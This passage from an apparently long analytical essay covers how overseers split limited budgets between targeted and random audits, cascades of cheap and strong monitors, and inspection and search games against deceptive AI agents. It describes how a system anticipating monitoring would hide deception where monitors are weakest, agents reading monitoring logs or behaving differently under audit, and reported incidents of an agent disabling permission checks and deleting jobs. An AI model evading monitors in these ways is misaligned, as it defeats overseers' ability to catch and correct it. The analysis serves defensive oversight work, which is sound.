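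The overseer cannot commit to a policy in advance (a later section discusses this), and she would stop monitoring if infractions stopped. Infractions therefore settle at a rate that gives her just enough reason to keep monitoring. At any given infraction rate, an overseer who values the information she gains from monitoring will monitor more than one who considers only the immediate benefit. Exploration therefore partly substitutes for commitment, because infractions have to become rarer before she monitors less.

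Suppose the costs and switching rates are as before, opportunities arise at a rate of 5 when risk is high, and the threshold is 89%. Under the myopic policy, the infraction rate during high-risk periods settles at about 4.1. If the overseer explores and weighs future and present losses equally, the rate settles at about 2, and her loss falls from 0.2 to 0.177.

Che and colleagues prove that exploration reduces infractions compared with the myopic policy, but not compared with the static one. In this example, the static policy has the lowest infraction rate, 1, because the overseer always monitors at an intensity of 89%. The burden of that monitoring cancels out the benefit of fewer infractions, so her loss is still 0.2.

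They also write that harsher penalties reduce infractions only if the overseer explores. This is right about the static policy, where she responds to a harsher penalty by monitoring less. But it conflicts with their own equilibrium condition for the myopic policy. If a harsher penalty lowered the threshold in the example from 89% to 71%, the myopic policy's infraction rate would fall from 4.1 to 2, while the overseer's loss would stay the same.

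The benefit of exploration disappears if the agents can see the overseer's record of detections, because they can then work out p and misbehave less when it is high and more when it is low. In the example, their infraction rate becomes 0.2/p, or 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 2 when p is 0.1. At that rate, the benefit of monitoring equals its cost for any p above 0.04, so knowing p more precisely can't improve her decision, and all three policies lose 0.2.

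### Combining targeted and random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, has long had to choose between checking where it expects to find problems and checking at random. It audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model of which returns are risky. Separate operational audits target the returns that look risky, and their results don't go into the estimate. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one set of audits could both target risky returns and estimate unpaid tax.

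Henderson and colleagues replayed the years 2006 to 2014 using the random audits, so they already knew what an audit of each tax return would find. Each year, a selection method could choose 600 returns out of more than 10,000, and it received the results a year later. It then had to estimate the average under-reporting in the whole population. All methods chose at random for the first two years because they had no results to learn from. They repeated the test 20 times, each time with a different 80% of the returns.

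The greedy method always chose the tax returns with the highest predicted under-reporting. Another method chose 10% of its audits at random and the rest greedily. Adaptive Bin Sampling, a new method, sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, picks a bin at random with riskier bins more likely to be picked, and then picks a random return from that bin. It can also guarantee audits of the few riskiest returns.

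| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the risk model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
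| Bin sampling, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The average error is how far off a method's estimates are once overestimates and underestimates cancel out across runs, and the spread is the standard deviation between runs. Greedy selection had the largest average error. Choosing 10% of the audits at random cut that error by more than half and reduced revenue by about 5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

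Bin sampling gets its small average error from weighting. Every return has a known chance of selection, so Henderson and colleagues can divide each result by that chance. To see how this works with transcripts, suppose an overseer has 1,000 suspicious transcripts, of which 20% are bad, and 9,000 that look safe, of which 1% are bad. She reads 400 suspicious ones and 100 safe-looking ones, chosen at random within each group. On average she finds 80 bad transcripts in the first group and one in the second. Counting 81 out of 500 would suggest that 16% of all transcripts are bad. But each suspicious transcript she read stands for 2.5, and each safe-looking one stands for 90, so the right calculation is

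80 × 2.5 + 1 × 90 = 290

or 2.9% of the 10,000, which is the true rate. The example also shows why such estimates vary so much. There is a 37% chance that she finds no bad transcript among the 100 safe-looking ones, and her estimate then falls to about 2%. Those 100 looks also have a cost, since she would have found about 20 bad transcripts by spending them on the suspicious group instead of one.

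An unbiased estimate can be less accurate in a given year than a biased one. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error is roughly 10% for the biased method, which combines 10% random audits with a model-based estimate, and 25% to 31% for bin sampling, which is unbiased. An overseer who needs one good guess might prefer the biased method, but averaging over many years would reduce the spread and not the bias. US agencies have less freedom to choose, because official guidance has required statistically valid estimates of improper payments.

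Greedy selection found the most unpaid tax, although its lead over every method except fully random selection was within the margin of error. It could benefit from its audit data, unlike Che and colleagues' myopic overseer, who gains nothing from hers, because an audit of one tax return also improves the model's predictions for similar returns and the method started with two years of random data. The returns also changed from year to year, and the model made mistakes, so the method kept auditing some returns that a random sample might have included. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population.

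Deliberate exploration can also target the wrong cases. One method tested on tax audits gave extra priority to returns whose under-reporting was hard to predict. It audited more people with high incomes than greedy selection did, but found no more unpaid tax. Under-reporting on high-income returns probably varied a lot for reasons the model couldn't learn. An overseer who checks wherever her monitor is least certain could similarly waste checks on tasks that are always hard to judge.

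*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) similarly proposes investigating high-risk insurance claims most often, but giving every claim some chance of selection. If investigators choose only the claims their model rates as risky, the model may never learn the true pattern of fraud.

### What carries over to AI agents

The model by Che and colleagues best fits a weakness that many agents can exploit until someone fixes it, and is less suited to a single agent that turns deceptive and stays that way. To use it, an overseer would also have to estimate, from only the infractions she catches, how often risk rises and falls and how often agents misbehave when it is high.

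The model assumes that full monitoring never misses an infraction or raises a false alarm. A real monitor may be unable to detect some tricks, so the overseer has to use some of its exploration to try different checking methods as well as check different agents.

The results on deterrence depend on more doubtful assumptions. AI agents would have to know roughly how likely they are to be caught, and care about the consequences. Each agent would also have to ignore how its own infraction affects later monitoring, but copies of one model might consider what happens to the other copies. The result about shared data is more useful in practice. If agents can read the monitoring logs or tell each other who was caught, they can reconstruct some of what the overseer knows, so she has good reason to keep her detection record where they can't reach it.

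The tax study used real audits, but taxpayers couldn't react to the selection methods being tested. Henderson and colleagues say some randomness is necessary for broad deterrence, because people who know they won't be audited may stop complying, but they didn't measure this effect. They also suggest using their approach for content moderation, where reviewers must remove the worst posts and estimate how common violations are. Reviewing agent transcripts is a similar job.

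Almost half of the random tax audits found misreporting of at least $200, but deception by AI agents is likely to be much rarer. If one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, a random check of 60 will find no deception 94% of the time. If Anthropic randomly chose five of the roughly 50 transcripts that reach a human each week, it would need 60 weeks to collect the 299 clean transcripts that rule out a failure rate of 1%. By then, the agents would probably be running on different models. Random checks on this scale can reveal a common problem that the targeted checks have missed, but they can't show that a rare one is absent.

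Setting aside some reviews for random checks is easier to justify for AI agents than for taxpayers. The IRS has faced pressure to cut its random audits, partly because they burden people who have done nothing wrong, whereas reading an honest agent's transcript doesn't burden the agent. Random checks will usually find less than checks of suspicious cases, so the overseer has to protect the reviews set aside for them when the budget is tight.

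Weighting the results corrects for how the overseer chose the transcripts, but not for deception that her reviewers miss. It also doesn't help if agents can tell which of their runs she will check. *Blindfold* (2026) shows that random audits of language-model agents give biased rates when the agents behave differently under audit.

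## How should the budget be split between cheap and expensive monitors?

So far, every look has used the same monitor, but an overseer usually has several, from a small classifier that costs almost nothing per transcript to an expert who may need an hour. A cascade uses them in order of cost. A cheap monitor scores every transcript, a stronger one reads those the cheap one flags, and people read those the stronger one also flags. Anthropic's offline monitoring, described earlier, works this way.

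### Finding ten transcripts in 100,000

Suppose 10 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive. The cheap monitor catches 80% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones. The strong monitor catches 90% and flags 2%. For now, assume the monitors make mistakes independently.

| Transcripts | Deceptive | Honest | Total | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
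| With a flag from the cheap monitor | 8 | 1,000 | 1,008 | 0.8% |
| With flags from both | 7.2 | 20 | 27 | 26% |

People who read the remaining 27 transcripts will find about seven real cases of deception. If the strong monitor had read 1,008 random transcripts instead, it would have found 0.09 deceptive ones on average. Using the cheap monitor to choose what the strong monitor reads increases the number of deceptive transcripts found per reading about 80 times, because the cheap monitor is 80 times as likely to flag a deceptive transcript as an honest one (a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.01).

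Running the strong monitor on everything would catch nine deceptive transcripts, but people would also have to read 2,000 honest ones. The cascade's first stage misses two deceptive transcripts, and even a perfect strong monitor couldn't catch them because it never receives them. The overseer can find those two only through the random checks discussed in the last section.

### Which transcripts to read first

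Most monitors return a score, so the overseer has to choose how high a score must be for a transcript to get a closer reading. If she can flag at most a given share of honest transcripts, she catches as many deceptive ones as possible by flagging every transcript whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. If many transcripts have exactly the cutoff ratio, she chooses at random which of them to flag.

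To see why, suppose a rule skips some transcripts with a ratio of 50 and flags others with a ratio of 20. Take a group of each kind, each containing 0.1% of all honest transcripts. The first group contains 5% of the deceptive transcripts and the second contains 2%. Flagging the first group instead of the second catches another 3% of the deceptive transcripts with the same number of false alarms. Swaps like this keep helping until the rule flags transcripts in order of their ratios, highest first.

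The same order is best when the budget limits the number of readings. If all transcripts have the same prior, a higher ratio means a higher probability of deception, so reading from the top finds the most cases. If the priors differ, the overseer ranks by posterior probability. If some transcripts also take longer to read, she divides that probability by the reading time, as in Blackwell's rule.

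The most common sign of deception isn't always the best one to follow up. Suppose 40% of deceptive transcripts and 2% of honest ones contain edits to test files, while 20% of deceptive transcripts and 0.1% of honest ones contain changes to logging settings, and none contains both. Test edits are then 20 times as common in deceptive transcripts as in honest ones, and logging changes are 200 times as common. If an overseer can read 1,000 transcripts and picks only ones with test edits, she finds 2.0 deceptive transcripts on average. If she first reads the 102 transcripts with logging changes and uses her remaining readings on those with test edits, she finds 3.8.

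She doesn't need to know the ratios as long as the scores rank transcripts in the right order. But a score of 0.7 may be routine for security work and alarming for spreadsheet work, so she may need to convert scores into ratios separately for each kind of task.

### When both monitors make the same mistakes

The strong monitor's 2% false alarm rate is an average over all honest transcripts. The cheap monitor has already flagged the honest transcripts that reach it, and the strong monitor may flag them for the same reason. If it flags 20% of them, people receive 207 transcripts instead of 27, and only 3.5% are deceptive. If it flags all of them, people receive 1,007.

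Shared misses affect a cascade differently, because it catches only what both monitors flag. If the catch rates stay at 80% and 90%, overlap between the misses helps slightly. Of ten deceptive transcripts, the cascade catches eight if the cheap monitor also misses the one that the strong monitor misses, compared with an average of 7.2 if the misses are independent. But overlap also makes the strong monitor a worse check on the cheap one. Given the two transcripts that the cheap monitor missed, the strong monitor would catch 1.8 on average if the misses were independent, but only one if they overlapped.

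Shared misses are a much bigger problem when real deception includes a trick that neither monitor was tested on. If five of the ten deceptive transcripts use such a trick, the cascade catches 3.6 instead of 7.2. Running the strong monitor on everything would catch only 4.5. The number of transcripts that reach people falls only from 27 to 24, so the overseer would probably not notice the extra misses.

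### What cheap monitors cost and catch

The best evidence on cheap monitors comes from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first classifier defence, mentioned earlier, raised running costs by 23.7%. Later that year, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) tested cheaper ways to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons. One was a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations the guarded model already produces. Another reused the whole model and retrained only its last layer.

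| Monitor | Compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, with an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

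The comparison covered false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The costs of the retrained layer and the first two probes are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential.

The cost of a two-stage cascade is

first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second stage. With a 0.1% probe, a second stage as large as the guarded model and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the guarded model's compute. In the tests, the best cascades were more than ten times cheaper than using the largest classifier on everything, with no significant loss of performance. Some did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since the first stage removed many prompts that would have caused false alarms at the second.

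A newer system shows how much the first stage can affect the total cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first built a cascade whose first stage cost a third as much per exchange as the second and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. The first stage therefore made up 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or 77%, of the total cost. They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which costs almost nothing and sent on 5.5% of traffic, and the total cost fell by a factor of eight. They paid people to attack each system, and counted an attack as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

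| System | Relative compute | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading everything | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system had the lowest rate of serious attacks, but that rate is based on a single successful attack. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 successes. The table is therefore better evidence that the savings did no obvious harm than that the cheapest system is the safest.

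The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifiers. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of two separate classifiers correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with a classifier's. Averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. An overseer adding a second monitor should therefore prefer one that works differently from the first, even if it is no more accurate.

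In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. Their chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Using the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave worse results than using Flash at every cost level.

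This cascade sends cases with middle scores to the second stage, whereas the Neyman–Pearson order starts with the highest scores. The cascade can act on the probe's score alone when the probe is confident, so a second reading is worthwhile only where it might change the decision. The highest scores still come first for an overseer who wouldn't accuse an agent without a human reading.

Agent transcripts are long, and some probes work poorly on long inputs. A probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of the attacks that Kramár and colleagues hid in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Their chosen probe, which scores the input by its most suspicious short stretch, missed 3% of them. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

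Detecting deception is probably harder than any of these tests. A dangerous request appears somewhere in the prompt, but a false report that all tests pass may look ordinary until somebody checks the tests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also had about 35,000 harmful examples to train on, and an overseer is unlikely to have nearly as many examples of real deception. Finally, the adversary in the jailbreak tests was a user, whereas a probe for deception reads the activations of the model under suspicion.

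### More flags than people can read

Lowering the cheap monitor's cutoff catches more deceptive transcripts but also passes on more of the honest ones. The next table uses invented but plausible catch rates for several cutoffs, with the same strong monitor as before. In the last column, people have time to review 50 transcripts and pick them at random from those they receive.

| Honest transcripts the cheap monitor flags | Deceptive ones it flags | Strong readings | Transcripts sent to people | Deceptive ones among them | Deceptive ones people read |
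|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 105 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8 | 1,008 | 27 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 9.2 | 5,009 | 108 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 20,008 | 409 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 100,000 | 2,009 | 9.0 | 0.2 |

Moving the cutoff from 1% to 5% takes 4,000 more readings by the strong monitor and sends people 1.1 more real cases, but people then read only about half as many real cases as before. Improving the cheap monitor would be a better use of the budget. If it caught 90% of deceptive transcripts while still flagging 1% of honest ones, people would read 8.1 real cases with almost no extra readings by the strong monitor.

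The overseer can avoid most of this loss by keeping the cheap monitor's scores and ranking the transcripts by both monitors' evidence. At the 5% cutoff, people would start with the 27 transcripts that also passed the stricter cutoff, then choose from the rest, and would read 7.5 real cases instead of 3.8. The probe cascade at Anthropic similarly combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier.

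Overload can also weaken deterrence. In the table, the chance that people read a given deceptive transcript falls from 72% at the 1% cutoff to 38% at the 5% cutoff. Someone who would behave only if the risk of discovery were at least 50% would therefore be deterred at the 1% cutoff but not at the 5% cutoff.

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a related problem between a regulator and a firm. When the regulator catches and punishes harmful conduct, the firm can pay to redesign it, and the regulator then has to detect the new version. The model has three equilibria: the firm complies, does harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning indefinitely. Investment in AI monitoring can end the constant redesign only if it exceeds a threshold. Below that, more monitoring can create more cases for the regulator without reducing total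 harm. The threshold rises if AI makes redesign cheaper for the firm. If people must review the AI's flags and have too little time, the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* attributes the difficulty to the agency taking too long to learn each new pattern of conduct. An AI company that blocks one trick at a time could have the same problem if its agents kept finding new ones, though the paper's model assumes an opponent that weighs penalties against gains.

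Reviewers should also check fewer outputs when the queue is long. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI outputs while other tasks wait. With a long queue, each minute of checking delays more tasks, so reviewers should check only outputs with a higher probability of error. That threshold should be lower if a missed error would do a lot of harm or if review is good at catching errors.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a backlog of this kind in spring 2026. The company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them and filter out or fix the faulty ones. A person had to judge each environment that the automated review flagged. In April, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments in use. It also found that reviewers had dismissed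 some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

Human reviewers therefore miss some real cases too. If they recognise only 80% of the real cases they read, the example's 7.2 falls to 5.8, and they may recognise even fewer when nearly every flag is false. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of cybersecurity staff who handle alerts, many of which are false, experience burnout.

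A budget that suits quiet periods may also be too small when something goes wrong. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) studies a monitor that sees every input for free and pays to check outcomes. The budget limits checks only while the system is safe, and the cost of checking can be large once that changes. If the number of deceptive transcripts in the example jumped from 10 to 1,000, people would receive 740 transcripts instead of 27. About 97% of those would be deceptive, so the overseer should probably stop the agents before reading more.

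### How much agent activity companies monitor

A cascade can catch only what its first stage covers. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and a post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the shares of internal traffic that the company's offline monitors read:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
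| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

This is roughly the tiering by risk that Srikumar and Nguyen recommend, with closer monitoring where an agent could do more damage. But according to the blog post, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor samples whole transcripts at that rate, it has only a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten incriminating transcripts. There would have to be about 350 of them for an even chance.

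Some activity was not monitored at all. The post describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored offline. An agent working for that employee started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

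In another case, a setting switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for outside contractors, and the logging of what the filters would have flagged, for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model later read every message that people sent in that period and flagged 1,197 transcripts. According to the blog post, 62 of the flagged transcripts weren't from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse. The company could run this cascade afterwards only because it had kept the transcripts.

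On 31 August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier agents. It also said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment in its internal cyber evaluations.

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring that covers a whole run at once.

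## What changes if the AI anticipates the monitoring?

Under Blackwell's rule, the overseer checked C first because a look at C had the best chance of a catch. That rule takes the priors as given. Suppose instead that a single AI system controls all three agents and chooses which one will act deceptively. If it knows the rule, it will avoid C, and an overseer with only one look will catch nothing. Always checking A would be no better, because the system would then use B or C. She has to pick an agent at random, with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

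### Hiding from a single look

The detection probabilities are still 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. If the overseer looks at A with probability x_A, she catches deception there with probability 0.2 × x_A. The system will pick the agent with the lowest chance of a catch, so she does best by making all three chances equal:

0.2 × x_A = 0.5 × x_B = 0.8 × x_C

The probabilities must therefore be in the ratio 1/0.2 : 1/0.5 : 1/0.8, or 5 : 2 : 1.25. These add up to 8.25, so she looks at A with probability 0.61, at B with 0.24 and at C with 0.15. She catches the system with probability 1/8.25, about 0.12, wherever it hides.

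No other policy guarantees a higher chance of detection, because the system can choose where to hide using the same three probabilities. Checking A then succeeds with probability 0.61 × 0.2, checking B with 0.24 × 0.5, and checking C with 0.15 × 0.8, each of which is about 0.12.

The overseer now checks A most often. A is the agent her monitor is least accurate on, and the system would hide its deception there if she checked it less. She can publish the probability of checking each agent without making the monitoring less effective, as long as she keeps the result of each random draw secret.

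In this example, randomising protects her against a system that knows her policy, and it loses little if nobody reacts to that policy. Always looking at C catches nothing if the system knows she will do so. If nobody reacts and the earlier priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are right, always looking at C catches the culprit with probability 0.16, only 0.04 more than the random policy.

### Repeated looks

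With six looks, the outcome also depends on whether the system can move the deceptive work from one agent to another between looks.

| Policy | Priors right, no reaction | System knows the policy but can't move | System knows the policy and can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, always at C | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| One look, random | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Six looks in Blackwell's order for the priors | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0 |
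| Six looks, each drawn afresh from the random mix | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

If the overseer keeps looking until she finds the deception, she tries to minimise the average number of looks and the system tries to maximise it. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, give an algorithm that solves this game to any accuracy when the deception can't move between hiding places. The overseer needs to randomise among at most as many search orders as there are hiding places. Each is a Blackwell order against the system's best hiding probabilities, and the orders differ only in how they break ties.

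In the three-agent example, the system's best plan is to use A with probability 0.68, B with 0.22 and C with 0.11. The overseer then needs 7.2 looks on average. Her best plan starts with A, almost always continues with B and then A, and puts C before the next look at A 42% of the time. From the sixth look on, the order is fixed. If she followed the list she made for the old priors, the system would choose A and she would need 8.6 looks.

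A target is harder to find if it can move after every failed look. Clarkson and Lin cite a 1962 solution by Norris, in which the average search length is the sum of t/q over the hiding places. Here that is 8.25 looks. The overseer achieves this by choosing a place at random for each look, independently of earlier looks, with probabilities 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15.

A predictable order does no harm in some searches for a target that can't move. Bui and colleagues describe a case where every look costs the same and has a detection probability of 0.5. With three agents, the overseer can check C, B and A, then repeat A, B, C until she finds the deception. She needs five looks on average wherever it is, because an agent checked late in the first round is checked early in every later round. This balance fails when detection probabilities are high, because too many searches end in the first round for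 later rounds to even out the average. With two agents that cost the same to check and a detection probability of 0.8 or more, no fixed order is optimal.

The overseer may not know when her budget will run out. Clarkson and Lin report a 2016 result by Lin and Singham that a single randomised search strategy maximises the guaranteed chance of detection for every possible deadline. This result again assumes that the target stays put.

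### The inspection game

An inspection game gives the system the option to behave, whereas in a search game it always does its deceptive work somewhere. Suppose the system gains 1 from a violation that nobody inspects. If the overseer inspects, she always catches the violation, and the system loses the gain and incurs a penalty of 9. The overseer loses 1 when she inspects and 20 when she misses a violation.

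Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the overseer always inspects, the agent behaves, so her inspections are wasted and she would rather stop. If she never inspects, the agent always violates, and she would rather start. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, both choose at random. If she inspects with probability x, a violation is worth

(1 − x) × 1 − x × 9 = 1 − 10x

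to the agent. It is willing to mix only if this is zero, so x is 10%. If the agent violates with probability y, an inspection saves the overseer 20y on average and costs 1, so she is willing to mix only if y is 5%.

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Raising the penalty to 99 changes the agent's payoff to 1 − 100x, which cuts the inspection rate to 1%. The violation rate stays at 5% because the overseer's costs haven't changed. She spends less on inspections but misses more violations, so her average loss is still 1. To reduce violations, she has to change her own costs. If an inspection cost 0.2 instead of 1, the violation rate would fall to 1%.

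An imperfect monitor raises both the inspection rate and the violation rate. If an inspection catches half of violations, the overseer has to inspect 20% of the time to make the agent indifferent between violating and complying, and the agent violates 10% of the time. If an inspection catches fewer than 10% of violations, a penalty of 9 can't deter the agent even if the overseer inspects constantly.

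### What commitment changes

If the overseer announces an inspection rate of 11% and the agent believes she will keep to it, a violation is worth 1 − 1.1 = −0.1 to the agent. The agent therefore behaves, and the overseer loses only what she spends on inspections.

| | Penalty | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 9 | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| No commitment | 99 | 1% | 5% | 1 |
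| Commitment | 9 | 11% | 0 | 0.11 |
| Commitment | 99 | 1.1% | 0 | 0.011 |

If the overseer can commit to an inspection rate in advance, a harsher penalty helps her, because she can inspect less and still deter deception. The commitment is hard to keep, since every inspection of a well-behaved agent looks like a waste. She could have software draw the sample and an outside auditor confirm that somebody read it. An overseer who can't commit may get part of the benefit from exploration, as described earlier.

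Committing to an inspection rate also makes errors about the agent more harmful. If the overseer announces a rate of 9%, the agent always violates, and her average loss is 18.3. If the agent's gain is 2 instead of 1, she needs to inspect more than 18% of the time, so 11% would fail just as badly. Without good estimates of the gain and the penalty, she should set the rate well above the calculated threshold.

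Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out what an auditor should announce when there are many agents and several kinds of claim. Their agents are people applying for benefits or credit. Each has a true type, such as a level of need, and may report a different one to get a larger payment. The auditor announces how likely she is to check each kind of claim and fines agents for false ones. If several equilibria are possible, Das and colleagues assume the worst one for her.

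In one of the paper's examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The fine for falsely claiming the larger payment is 4, and an audit costs 1. If the auditor checks large claims with probability p, a false one is worth 2 − 4p on average. An honest small claim is worth 1, so applicants lie if p is below 1/4 and tell the truth if it is above. At exactly 1/4, the worst equilibrium gives the auditor 0.25 per applicant, but just above 1/4 she gets almost 1.875. No probability is best, because she can always do slightly better by moving closer to 1/4, but the paper's algorithm gets her as close to 1.875 as she likes.

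The auditor never checks the smallest claim, because nobody gains by making it falsely. An overseer of AI agents could likewise check reports that all tests pass and skip admissions of failure, provided that agents gain nothing by falsely admitting failure.

Das and colleagues also compare a fixed policy with an adaptive one that sets audit probabilities after seeing how many people make each claim. When audits cost money but their number isn't capped, the adaptive policy has no advantage if fines rise proportionally no faster than payments and each applicant is too small to affect the totals. This is consistent with the benefits of adapting described earlier, because the auditor here responds only to the overall mix of claims, not to evidence against an individual.

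With a fixed budget, the number of claims matters. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in the example and the auditor can make 200 audits. If everyone is honest, she receives 500 large claims and can check 40% of them, so honesty pays. If everyone claims the larger payment, she can check only 20%, and lying pays. Either situation can sustain itself. Das and colleagues show that the lying equilibrium exists under any policy when the budget is at most

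n × (highest payment − next highest payment) / fine for the highest claim

where n is the number of applicants. In the example that is 250 audits. With slightly more than 250 available, the auditor can threaten enough checks to break up mass lying, yet she uses only about 125 when everyone is honest. An overseer of AI agents may therefore need review capacity that goes unused while they all behave.

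### Oversight as a security game

The audit model and the committed inspector model are both Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and the other side observes it before acting. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender divides limited protection among several targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to schedule patrols.

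*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games, which model how to divide limited defences against an attacker who anticipates the plan, for AI oversight. Auditors would use them to choose which human feedback to recheck before a model trains on it, evaluators to divide reviewers among fields such as medicine and coding, and companies to decide which model to trust with which task.

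Suppose one reviewer can cover medicine, law or coding, and an attack she misses does harm of 10 in medicine, 4 in law or 2 in coding. If she always covers medicine, the attacker chooses law and does harm of 4. If she covers each field a third of the time, the attacker chooses medicine and does harm of 6.7 on average. She does best by covering medicine 71% of the time and law 29%, which limits the expected harm to 2.9 in either field. She never covers coding, because an attack there does harm of only 2.

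The proposal includes no experiment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the harms are hard to estimate, that human and automated reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and that many AI tasks combine steps that are hard to divide into separate targets. They also apply the theory mainly to people and institutions, and avoid treating the model as the strategic player. The proposal is therefore easier to defend when the adversary is a person who tampers with training data than when it is a model that deceives its overseer.

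### Training the agent and the monitor against each other

Other researchers do treat the model as a player, but during training, when rewards and penalties change its behaviour directly. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. Their equilibrium is the inspection game in more general form:

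audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving / difference between its rewards for good and bad verdicts

rate of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

With a gain of 1, a difference of 10, a reward of 20 for a catch, an audit cost of 1 and no penalty for false alarms, the solver misbehaves 5% of the time and the auditor checks 10% of the time, as before. Adding a false alarm penalty of 5 raises misbehaviour to 24%, because the auditor becomes reluctant to check. Without that penalty, raising the reward for a catch to 100 would cut misbehaviour from 5% to 1%. An overseer who can't make a convincing promise could therefore delegate inspection to a monitor that earns more for each catch.

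Agarwal and colleagues show that learning systems won't in general settle at this equilibrium, so they change the rewards as training proceeds. In their experiment, a language model either writes code or declines to answer, and a second model tries to write a test that the code fails. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chooses one of eight sets of rewards according to how well each has worked so far.

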